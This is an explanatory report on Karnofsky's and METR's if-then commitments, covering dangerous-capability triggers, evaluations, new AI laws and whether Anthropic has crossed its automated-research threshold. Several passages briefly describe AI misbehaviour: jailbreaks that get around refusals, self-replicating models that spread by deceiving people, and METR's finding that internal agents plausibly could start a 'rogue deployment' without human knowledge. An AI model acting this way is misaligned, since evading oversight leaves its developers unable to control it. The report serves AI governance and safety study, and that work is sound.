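# Karnofsky's and METR's Case for If-Then Commitments on Dangerous AI Capabilities

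## What is an if-then commitment, and why did Karnofsky and METR propose it?

An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model has a specific dangerous capability, its developer will delay building or releasing it until specific protections are in place. The capability is called the trigger, and the protections are called mitigations. A company can make this promise voluntarily, or a regulator can require it. As long as no model comes near the trigger, the developer has to do little more than test its models regularly.

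METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in September 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, METR asked each developer to write down how much capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable until the protections improved. METR was already advising several parties on such policies, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced the first one that month. METR credited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. METR also had a mild interest of its own in the scheme, since it builds the kind of test these policies depend on.

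Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. In September 2024, as a visiting scholar, he published a primer on if-then commitments, a name he borrowed from another paper, for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank on international affairs. METR had written mainly for companies, but Karnofsky wrote about a form of rule that governments and safety institutes could use as well. He calls the trigger a "tripwire", which is what most companies call a "capability threshold".

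Karnofsky had a large personal stake in the subject through his wife, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, whose brother Dario runs the company. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away", and that his wife had no immediate plan to give up all her equity. He also wrote that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that the measures he favoured would tend to lower the value of that equity, if they affected it at all. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic full-time. The company confirmed to Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, so he now helps design the policy of the first company to try if-then commitments. This conflict doesn't make his arguments wrong, but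 it is a reason to examine carefully his judgements about how soon the law should bind companies, such as his view in 2024 that it was probably too early for policymakers to prescribe particular commitments.

### The weapons-advice example

Karnofsky explains the structure with one example, which METR had used in a shorter form. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer both know how and want to. If a model could coach an amateur as well as a human expert can, this scarcity of expertise would no longer offer protection, because anyone with access to the model could get expert-level help.

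The trigger in Karnofsky's example is a model that can interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. As an illustration, he says "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent, and the person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one point of reference.

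The "then" part sets two conditions. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice out of it, and may store the model only where a terrorist would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Neither condition would be enough without the other. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding patterns of dialogue ("jailbreaks") that get around the refusals. Even if someone solved that problem, a person who stole the weights could remove the refusals with further training. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or keep such a model, and Karnofsky notes that this probably means pausing development once there are signs that the trigger is near.

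Developers of open models publish the weights for anyone to download. Applied strictly, the same reasoning would forbid this for any model past the trigger, but Karnofsky doesn't go that far. He argues that open models have large benefits, and that some risks may be serious enough to justify stronger security for a company's own model but not serious enough to justify giving up open release.

If-then commitments depend on knowing when a model has reached the trigger. The ideal test would be a controlled experiment that recruits determined people without expertise, gives half of them the model, and compares how many in each group succeed in making and releasing a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes a series of substitutes, each cheaper and less direct than the last. Participants could attempt harmless laboratory tasks of comparable difficulty, though this is still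 slow and expensive. A human expert could play the part of a future model over a chat channel, which would show where advice helps most and whether the feared kind of coaching works at all. Transcripts from those sessions could then supply questions for quick automated tests. The cheapest substitutes are plain sets of questions on biology and chemistry, which were the most common sort of test when he wrote.

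The cheap tests are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a competent weapons adviser. A model that does well may still not be one, since it may, for instance, have memorised similar questions from its training data. Low scores can also mislead if the testers failed to get the model's best performance, which is why several companies promised to put serious effort into getting it.

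Because the tests are rough and a model keeps improving between them, a commitment needs a safety buffer, meaning that protections are required some way before the real danger point. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which Karnofsky quotes, gives the clearest numbers. The company would test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts gains from better algorithms, and it aimed to set its tests so that they gave warning at a sixth of the level it considered dangerous. If that level is T, a model just below T/6 at one test could grow fourfold to about two thirds of T by the next, which would catch it. That leaves a factor of 1.5 for training that continues while the evaluators work. With a buffer of three instead of six, a model that just escaped the warning could reach 1.33T before the next test. These numbers rest on guesses, since nobody could measure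 T or ensure that a set of test questions would trigger the warning at a sixth of it.

### Three arguments and their limits

Karnofsky and METR both begin with the disagreement over when dangerous AI models will arrive. People who expect them very soon and people who expect none for decades will not agree on what to do today, but they may well agree on what to do if such a model appears. Those who are worried expect this kind of commitment to produce real protections before long, while those who aren't expect it to produce some testing and little else. METR offered it as a compromise both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry.

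The bargain holds only as far as both groups trust the tests, a condition METR itself set. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a trigger capability completely, so people who think the danger is huge and imminent are unlikely to find the framework cautious enough. A month after publication, METR edited its post because readers feared it would seem to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global pause, a question on which its own staff disagreed. The bargain also offers nothing to people at the other extreme, who think it is never useful to weigh a technology's costs and benefits in advance. It is a compromise for the many people between these positions.

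Disagreement over when models will reach the weapons trigger has also narrowed since. In 2024 Karnofsky judged that even the best models were not close to it. By the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve companies' policies, OpenAI had reported that its deep research model, before any mitigations, was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anyone who had signed up expecting only to run tests was by then facing greater demands.

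A more practical argument for if-then commitments is that they help companies plan. If a company has named the protections that a trigger requires, it can work out whether to hire security engineers or people who study jailbreaks, which it can't do from a general resolve to be careful. If it also forecasts when its models will reach the trigger, it has a deadline. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's statement that its security, trust and safety, red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weak points) and interpretability teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3, the protections its policy attached to its first serious triggers. This is thin evidence because Anthropic is describing itself, though a claim about hiring is at least concrete. Karnofsky also hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies that could not release powerful models without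 strong protections would compete on those protections.

If-then commitments could also inform regulation. Governments move slowly, and in 2023 nobody knew which tests to require or which protections each result should trigger, but companies could start trying out both immediately. METR expected several developers to write policies, outsiders to criticise them, and the details to be worked out in use. Lawmakers would then eventually have working practices to draw on and experienced people to hire.

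Both METR and Karnofsky acknowledged weaknesses in the approach. Karnofsky described the work as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that much of it might look ill-conceived within a year or two. If AI progressed quickly enough, the commitments might not be ready in time to contain the risks. METR worried that tests would miss early warnings or give constant false alarms. The most important risks may also be ones nobody has thought of, and nobody can write triggers for those. Karnofsky's partial answer is that some protections, above all security for model weights, would help against many dangers at once, including unforeseen ones. He also thought the framework was a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, where it may be better to watch and react.

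The most serious limit is that the commitments are voluntary. Karnofsky wrote that one should not expect such commitments to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities". Any given capability also gets cheaper to build over time, which brings in developers who have made no commitments. If only careful developers slow down, careless ones gain an advantage, so both Karnofsky and METR allowed for escape clauses. Karnofsky thought the framework would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination, with rules stricter than companies would write for themselves.

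### What the law took up

Karnofsky's paper gives a rough timetable. For a year or two, more institutions would publish voluntary commitments. Formal industry standards and outside audits would come next, and perhaps two or so years later, policymakers could write regulations based on what had proved practical. Law arrived sooner than that. The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and California enacted SB 53 that autumn. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed, with Illinois's governor signing the latter on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty 2026). Audits are behind the timetable, and the first American legal duty to commission one starts in 2028.

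| Law | Framework | Duty to stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Signatories give it to the EU's AI Office; a public summary only where needed | Yes, for signatories, by criteria they set themselves | Rules apply since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Public | None beyond what the developer's own framework promises | In force since January 2026 |
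| New York RAISE Act | Public, in more detail than in California | None beyond the developer's own framework | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Public, from 2028 | None beyond the developer's own framework | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start a year later |

The European text comes closest to what Karnofsky and METR had in mind. The AI Act obliges companies that train the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Code sets out one way of complying. The Code's wording, on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, contains nearly every part of an if-then commitment. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They describe the mitigations each tier would require and estimate when they will reach those tiers.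 They also leave a safety margin, partly to allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability. Measure 4.2 adds the commitment to delay, since signatories "will only proceed with the development", sale or use of a model if they have determined that the risks are acceptable.

That is a halting rule, though a company applies it to itself. The signatory defines the tiers and decides what is acceptable, and must justify both to the AI Office. Signing is voluntary. According to METR's comparison of these laws (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories, while Meta declined and must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The European Commission has had powers to enforce the Act since August 2, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among them.

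The American laws are weaker on this point. SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a framework that describes their capability thresholds, their mitigations, and how they review both "as part of the decision to deploy". The law doesn't specify what that decision should be, but it makes the published framework binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It therefore requires a company to stop only if the company's current framework commits it to stopping. Anthropic removed its implied promise to pause from its policy in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 came into force.

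Part of the reason is political. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) recounts that California's governor vetoed a broader safety bill in 2024 as too burdensome for developers, then convened a group of experts whose advice informed SB 53. SB 53 focuses on transparency and risk management and creates no new liability for harm. New York and Illinois used the same template. New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, but as METR points out, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. Latham & Watkins (2026) put the Illinois penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

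The Code and SB 53 resemble the companies' voluntary policies, and METR's survey prints passages from both beside the matching parts of those policies. The policies' influence on the two documents is harder to prove, although the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter say they worked through several rounds of comments from AI companies, civil society and independent experts. The two documents now also influence guidance for companies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for developers, draws first on the Code and second on the companies' own policies and SB 53.

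On balance, the testbed argument has held up for the procedures but much less well for the strictness of the requirements. Thresholds, published frameworks and risk assessments went from company documents into law within about two years. But the three states mostly require each company to follow whatever it chose to write, although METR had predicted that outsiders would want higher standards than developers set for themselves, and Karnofsky had said the rules should be stricter.

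State laws may yet require more. On November 17, 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, and large developers must register with the state by January 1 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The governor has said that New York could later require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Congress could also override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by one Republican and one Democratic House member that would do so for three years.

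## Why is automated AI research a trigger, and how would a company know it had been reached?

Automated AI research means AI doing the research and engineering that improves AI. In the 2023 post that introduced responsible scaling policies, METR mentioned it only in a parenthesis, alongside human extinction, as a case where adequate protection would be "extraordinarily hard" and an indefinite pause might follow. Apart from weapons advice, the capability that METR worked through there was "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. Terrorists or hostile states could release such a model as a computer worm that spreads by deceiving people as well as by exploiting software, and it might be impractical to shut down.

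*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, December 2024) lists automated AI research as one of six candidate triggers. Two of the others concern chemical and biological weapons: guiding a nonexpert through making a basic weapon, and raising a moderately resourced state programme to the level of a well-funded team of top experts. Two concern hacking: raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services, and greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws. The remaining trigger is making professional persuasion far cheaper per vote or mind changed.

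Companies had already published triggers but explained little about how they chose them, so Karnofsky set out five criteria. There should be a plausible account of how the capability would harm society. The protections against it should be hard to put in place, since a company can adopt easy ones at once. Without those protections, the potential damage should be very high. He looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The capability should be described concretely enough to guide the design of tests, and it should be one that might emerge fairly soon. The damage criterion excludes many capabilities. Helping fraudsters, for instance, may not meet it, because early incidents might lead banks to invest in detection before losses grew that large.

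The criterion about tests led Karnofsky to the "limit eval", the hardest test of a capability that a company could in principle run and use for decisions within a year or so. For weapons advice, the model might have to guide an amateur through an entire safe task that is as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, because success in a controlled test doesn't guarantee success in the real world, but nobody would have a practical way to find out. The company should then arguably assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. Limit evals also help companies design cheaper tests, each of which can check for a simpler skill that the limit eval requires.

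### From a few hundred researchers to hundreds of thousands

A model reaches Karnofsky's AI research trigger if it can do all the work of the main capability research teams at a top AI company, or the equivalent, for about what those people cost in pay and computing. It also reaches the trigger if it leads, by any mechanism, to dramatically faster AI progress than in 2022–2024, a period he chose because progress was fast and the data are good.

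Karnofsky's argument starts from the small number of people who do AI research, with probably no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers on each of the top teams in 2024. A company can run many copies of a trained model, so a model that could do their work might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands of them. AI progress could then be far faster, and the improved models would do the next round of research, which is why he calls it a feedback loop.

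Models might quickly become far better than people at weapons development, hacking and persuasion, and a company that had planned for its other triggers one at a time might then meet several at once. Development methods would also change quickly, and a method that nobody had time to check might produce a model with dangerous goals of its own. A lead of a few months could also give one company or country far more capable models than anyone else had. Karnofsky feared that this would upset the balance of power and reward whoever raced ahead with the least care.

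The definition alone doesn't imply a jump from hundreds of researchers to hundreds of thousands. If an automated researcher costs as much as a human one, 100,000 of them would cost as much as 100,000 humans. The jump would therefore happen only if running costs fell well below salaries, or if companies paid for far more research labour than they could ever have hired. The extra researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and copying a model doesn't produce more chips. The feedback loop could be real but much slower than the number of researchers suggests.

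Karnofsky had another reason for the trigger, which holds even if the loop is weak. Skill at AI research is an early sign of skill at research in general, including in fields such as robotics and surveillance. It will probably appear first because developers are especially likely to train for it, experiments give quick results, and little of the work requires physical presence. Automated AI research would also show whether models working together can carry out long, complex projects, which would help in judging what they could do in the wrong hands.

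Because so many risks could arrive at once, he thought that preparation might have to cover even those that seemed far-off. He listed three protections:

- regulatory oversight and international coordination, so that a race for a self-reinforcing lead would not end in violent conflict;
- security strong enough to protect model weights from well-resourced espionage programmes;
- a plan for preventing and detecting models that seek power against their developers' wishes, ideally with wide agreement among alignment researchers.

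The security item is the only one a company could mostly achieve alone, and it is very demanding. The case for requiring these measures is also less settled than the case for the weapons trigger, for which Karnofsky could cite the trillions of dollars that Covid-19 cost. He gave no damage estimate for automated research, and he called the gravest risks, rogue AI and global imbalances of power, "speculative and highly debatable".

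### The thresholds companies wrote down

By December 2025, six of the twelve companies in METR's survey listed automated AI research among their dangerous capabilities. Some of their thresholds are based on what a model can do, and others on how the pace of progress changes.

| Company | What the model can do | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI R&D-4: fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | AI R&D-5: dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling |
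| OpenAI | High: help as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher, against a 2024 baseline. Critical: act as a superhuman research scientist | Critical (alternative test): a generational improvement in one fifth of the 2024 time, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Automation level 1: fully automate any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at comparable cost | Acceleration level 1: AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, through use of the model |
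| Microsoft | High: do several days' worth of general work, or nearly all coding at expert level. Critical: fully automate AI research at a fraction of labour costs | Critical also involves a major acceleration |
| Amazon | Replace human researchers and fully automate the making of frontier models that pose severe risks | No separate test |
| Magic | Effectively replace high-level machine-learning researchers | Alternatively, dramatic acceleration in effective compute scaling |

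Meta has no such trigger. It treats automated research as something that could strengthen other capabilities, and considers it when testing for those. A Meta model that automated research would therefore require new protections only if it also came close to a threshold for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons. Europe's Code of Practice also has no separate category for automated research, but it names self-improvement as one way people could lose control of a model, and signatories must define risk tiers for loss of control.

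OpenAI's Critical threshold has the clearest numbers. It gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. If four weeks is one fifth of the 2024 time, the same step took about 20 weeks then. Twelve weeks at the faster pace would bring three such steps, which would have taken 60 weeks at the old one. OpenAI calls this speed test a lagging indicator, and the lag is a serious drawback. By the time the company had confirmed that the pace had held "sustainably for several months", its models would already be several generations ahead of those it had when the acceleration began. An if-then commitment should have protections in place before the danger point, so the speed test isn't enough without an earlier warning. OpenAI's alternative test, a superhuman research agent, is meant as a leading indicator, but a company that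 waited for one would still be acting late.

Anthropic's speed threshold is much lower than OpenAI's. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in February 2026 the company replaced both of its levels with one, which is reached when a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The company had previously used the same measure to define AI R&D-5. In OpenAI's example, doubling the speed would cut the 20 weeks to ten rather than four. Anthropic could therefore reach its first serious trigger well before OpenAI reached its highest, even if their models were equally good.

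### Replacing researchers and speeding up research

Karnofsky's definition covers both replacing researchers and speeding up research because either can happen without the other. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for writing and debugging code and four for deciding what to try and judging the results. A model that cuts the coding time to one week doubles the pace, even though it can't do any researcher's whole job. But if a team spends most of its time waiting for experiments to finish on a fixed number of chips, a model could take over all the staff's tasks at the same cost and barely change the pace.

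Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI labour, such as a larger supply of chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes how Anthropic's July 2026 policy accounts for this. The threshold is reached only if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly result from AI automating that research, rather than from growth in computing or other inputs.

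Anthropic's earlier arguments often relied on whether a model could replace its researchers. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview cited task tests, a staff survey and examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's researchers. The company acknowledged that the model's gains were above the previous trend but attributed them to causes other than AI-accelerated research. Its main reason for finding the threshold uncrossed was that the model did not seem close to substituting for research scientists and engineers. In July Anthropic reported the same of Claude Opus 5 and again found the threshold uncrossed. This evidence is relevant, but the threshold by then concerned the speed of research, which can double well before a model can replace researchers.

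METR (2026) had already judged in May 2026 that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. It also thought the staff survey provided little evidence, given its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Outsiders could check little of the report's other evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

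### Measuring skill and speed

The obvious way to test whether a model can replace researchers is to give it real research tasks. Karnofsky cited several early attempts, including RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks that METR released in 2024. He also recognized that some of the most important research takes months and a large computing budget, so short tests leave it out.

Many of the short tests have since become too easy for models. *When AI builds itself* describes Anthropic's account of CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. Success rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. METR's tests are also close to their limit. They measure a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR put Claude Mythos Preview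 at "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what it could measure without new tasks. A high score on a test that has become too easy neither rules out nor proves that a model can run a research programme. Karnofsky wanted limit evals for this situation.

Measuring speed avoids some of this difficulty, but it requires access to a company's internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest attempt so far. Over eleven weeks, a small team examined training compute, staffing, surveys, and performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain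 the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against the worry that a shortage of chips would stall the feedback loop.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this lower result could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate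 the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. The acceleration looks real, but its size remains uncertain, especially for open-ended work that benchmarks measure poorly.

A doubling would fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold test. Google's acceleration level has no number, and a doubling would arguably count as progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

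When a company tests matters as much as what it measures. METR argued in 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release. Automated research is the clearest case, since a company can use a model to build its successor without ever selling access to the first model. A test just before release could come months too late. OpenAI's Critical threshold addresses this by requiring safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. For the same reason, Williams and Freund welcomed Anthropic's decision to cover some internal models in its risk reports.

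According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR, an outside tester, also studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of the year. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge. This danger differs from that of fast research, but it also arises inside the companies, well before any public release.

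### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version, which METR could read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the speed-up could plausibly be above two overall. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Not yet" is accurate for that figure, but it gave the public a poor idea of how close the company was to two.

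METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true, since a threshold set before the danger point should be crossed while the risk is still low.

In its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low and wrote that the model remained "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". In early November, the company said in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

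Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study and was writing in a personal capacity, thinks Anthropic has already reached the trigger. The wording of the July policy supports this view, since the company need only expect a doubling and AI need only be a plausible cause. METR's estimate of 1.9 is close enough to two, and the outlook for further acceleration clear enough, that a company denying it has reached the trigger should have to show why. But the answer depends on whether one counts all progress or only AI's contribution. If AI caused 80 percent of a rise from 1 to 1.9, its contribution brings the pace only to about 1.7. Cotra says the policy counts overall progress, whereas Anthropic's public statement in August was about how much AI was speeding up the work.

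Days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic released the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and again did not declare the research threshold reached. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) objected to this decision, citing METR's figure. He accepted the company's judgement that the model had not reached its higher biology threshold, and tentatively agreed that misalignment risk remained low, but complained that Anthropic had never made clear what result would trigger the biology threshold. The research threshold does have a number, but Anthropic still decides which estimate to compare with it, and the company has had reasons not to declare the threshold reached.

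## What did Karnofsky and METR say a company should do at a trigger?

METR's 2023 post contains no flat rule that a company must pause when a model reaches a trigger. Instead, METR listed five things that a good policy should cover:

- **limits**: which findings about a model would mean that further scaling is, or may well be, unsafe;
- **protections**: which of the developer's current safeguards are needed to contain the risk;
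- **evaluation**: how the developer will catch early warning signs in time;
- **response**: what the developer will do if a model passes the limits and protections can't quickly catch up;
- **accountability**: how outsiders can check and criticise what the developer does, and how it will avoid rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

METR phrased the response component as a question about whether the developer is "prepared to pause further capability improvements" until its protections are good enough. A company could in principle answer no, but METR plainly hoped for a yes. It wrote of developers "committing to gate scaling" on test results, and it expected development to halt wherever accurate tests found dangerous capabilities.

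How much a developer had to stop depended on which protection was missing. In METR's weapons example, a company that couldn't keep users from getting help with a bioweapon would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. If the company couldn't protect the model's weights from theft, it would secure them as well as it could and build no more models with that capability until its security was good enough. For a model able to copy itself and acquire resources, METR suggested confining it to extremely secure settings, pausing further development, or both.

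METR reserved the longest pause for capabilities that no available protection could handle, such as automated AI research. Adequate protection might require major advances in the basic science of AI safety, and the timing of those advances would be unpredictable. METR said a policy "might commit to an indefinite pause in such circumstances", which made this an option for companies rather than one of the five components.

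In its October 2023 edit, METR also described these policies as a first step that safety-minded developers could take themselves, and said it did not mean them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future".

### The pause Karnofsky wanted and the one he backed

Karnofsky published his own position the same month, in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if advanced AI came fairly soon on roughly the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on general improvements to AI beyond the state of the art, production of more hardware for large training runs, and algorithmic advances that contributed much to either scaling or capability. The pause would lift only when it was clear how to go a little further with negligible catastrophic risk, and it would resume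 before the risk stopped being negligible. He thought this cycle could plausibly last decades or more.

Karnofsky had no settled view on whether to campaign for such a pause, because a campaign might produce only part of one. A temporary ban on large training runs, for instance, might leave companies free to improve their algorithms and accumulate chips, and progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He thought, with little confidence, that an American law against training runs above the current scale would probably be good if it had broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first. He thought executive orders would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next administration was likely to overturn them. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) similarly thought a lasting and well-enforced global pause could reduce risk significantly,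 but found the case for a pause in the West alone, without limits on new hardware, more ambiguous.

Karnofsky saw conditional pausing as a compromise that many more people could accept. Someone who considered the risks far-fetched, or who mainly wanted the United States to stay ahead, might still agree that certain findings would justify stopping. He thought the most valuable step was agreeing that the world had to prepare for a pause, since people could revise the conditions later. He expected a broader consensus to make good regulation easier. Even if political support for strict laws never came, he thought it would be "a major benefit for industry standards to include conditional pauses".

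A year later, in his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky included delay, "if needed", in the definition of an if-then commitment. A pause would probably start at the warning signs rather than at the trigger itself. He also quoted a pledge that sixteen companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 not to develop or deploy a model at all, "in the extreme", if no mitigation could keep its risks below their thresholds. The passage he quoted makes no exception for what rivals do.

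Karnofsky did not write a separate pause rule for automated AI research. Under the general rule, a company would have to wait until the protections he listed for that trigger were in place. One of them was international coordination, which no company can achieve alone. On a strict reading, the company would have to wait for governments, which is close to the indefinite pause METR had mentioned.

### The escape clause

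METR thought that the policies it proposed could fail to reduce risk, or even increase it, if only careful developers slowed down. It suggested that developers include escape clauses to allow some flexibility in that case.

METR's version of the clause lets a developer continue scaling only if it believes that other companies' continued scaling poses unacceptably high risks and it has exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. Even then, it may continue only "in some scenarios", and must work with governments on immediate limits that would bind every developer, itself included. It must tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe, but METR didn't include the general public in this list. The developer must also describe the danger as immediate and be accountable for the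 decision to proceed.

Karnofsky's sample clause, in the Carnegie Endowment primer, is much looser than METR's. A company might stop adhering to its commitments if a developer that doesn't adhere to them "is close to building more capable models than ours". This depends on a rival's progress, not on the level of danger, and the company need not try anything else first or admit that its work is unsafe. Karnofsky referred readers to METR for more detailed language. He also hoped the situation was not imminent, because the few developers likely to build the next generation of leading models had shown interest in if-then commitments. But a company in a close race could invoke his clause at almost any time, whereas under METR's, continuing its work would be an emergency measure.

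### Were these policies a kind of pause?

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that such policies were the practical form of a pause. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause and not a permanent stop presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and can press companies and governments to write that condition into their policies. A bare call to "pause" gave them nothing definite to enact. He also argued that strict conditions were easier to win for models that didn't exist yet, because companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than present ones. He expected governments to base binding rules on the voluntary policies, and wanted people to campaign for that.

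Hubinger's plan had no safety condition for models that might be capable of a takeover. Researchers could test whether a model was able to do something harmful if it tried, but they had no reliable test of whether it would try. He wanted policies to leave the condition explicitly blank until researchers understood the inner workings of models well enough to fill it in. If they never did, scaling would stay blocked. So he was asking pause advocates for a resumption condition that he couldn't yet supply himself in the case that worried them most. When a critic pressed him on this, he said every story of success has to assume a solution to some unsolved problem. This is a fair defence of his optimism, but it weakens his complaint that pause advocates were too vague.

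Others attacked the policies as vague in the comments under *RSPs are pauses done right*. One commenter wanted named tests and stated consequences for particular scores, and thought the plan for the most dangerous class of model amounted to asking for trust. The same person disliked that METR placed supporters of a moratorium at one end of a spectrum, arguing that the odds of a moratorium depend partly on whether respected groups call it unrealistic.

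Joe Collman objected to the name "responsible scaling" because it assumes that scaling will continue, which is the point in dispute, just as a "responsible fishing policy" implies that fishing will continue. He suggested "responsible training and deployment policy" instead, and wanted companies to say openly that a pause might last for years. He also wanted each company to publish separate policies for what it would do alone and what it would do under an agreement with other companies or countries. Anthropic's February 2026 policy roughly separates the two.

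Another commenter defended the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which had asked for a pause of at least six months on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. In the thread under *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger asked how much longer than six months the pause should last and when it would end. The commenter agreed that the end conditions might well resemble a responsible scaling policy, but wanted a moratorium until such policies were widely acceptable internationally. The commenter thought nobody's intuitions were good enough to put the risk of extinction below 1 percent for each tenfold increase in computing, and noted that a 1 percent risk means 80 million expected deaths. The two largely agreed on the form of the rules but disagreed about what to do until the rules were ready. Hubinger would let development continue unless a test detected danger, while the commenter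 would stop it until there were tests that worked.

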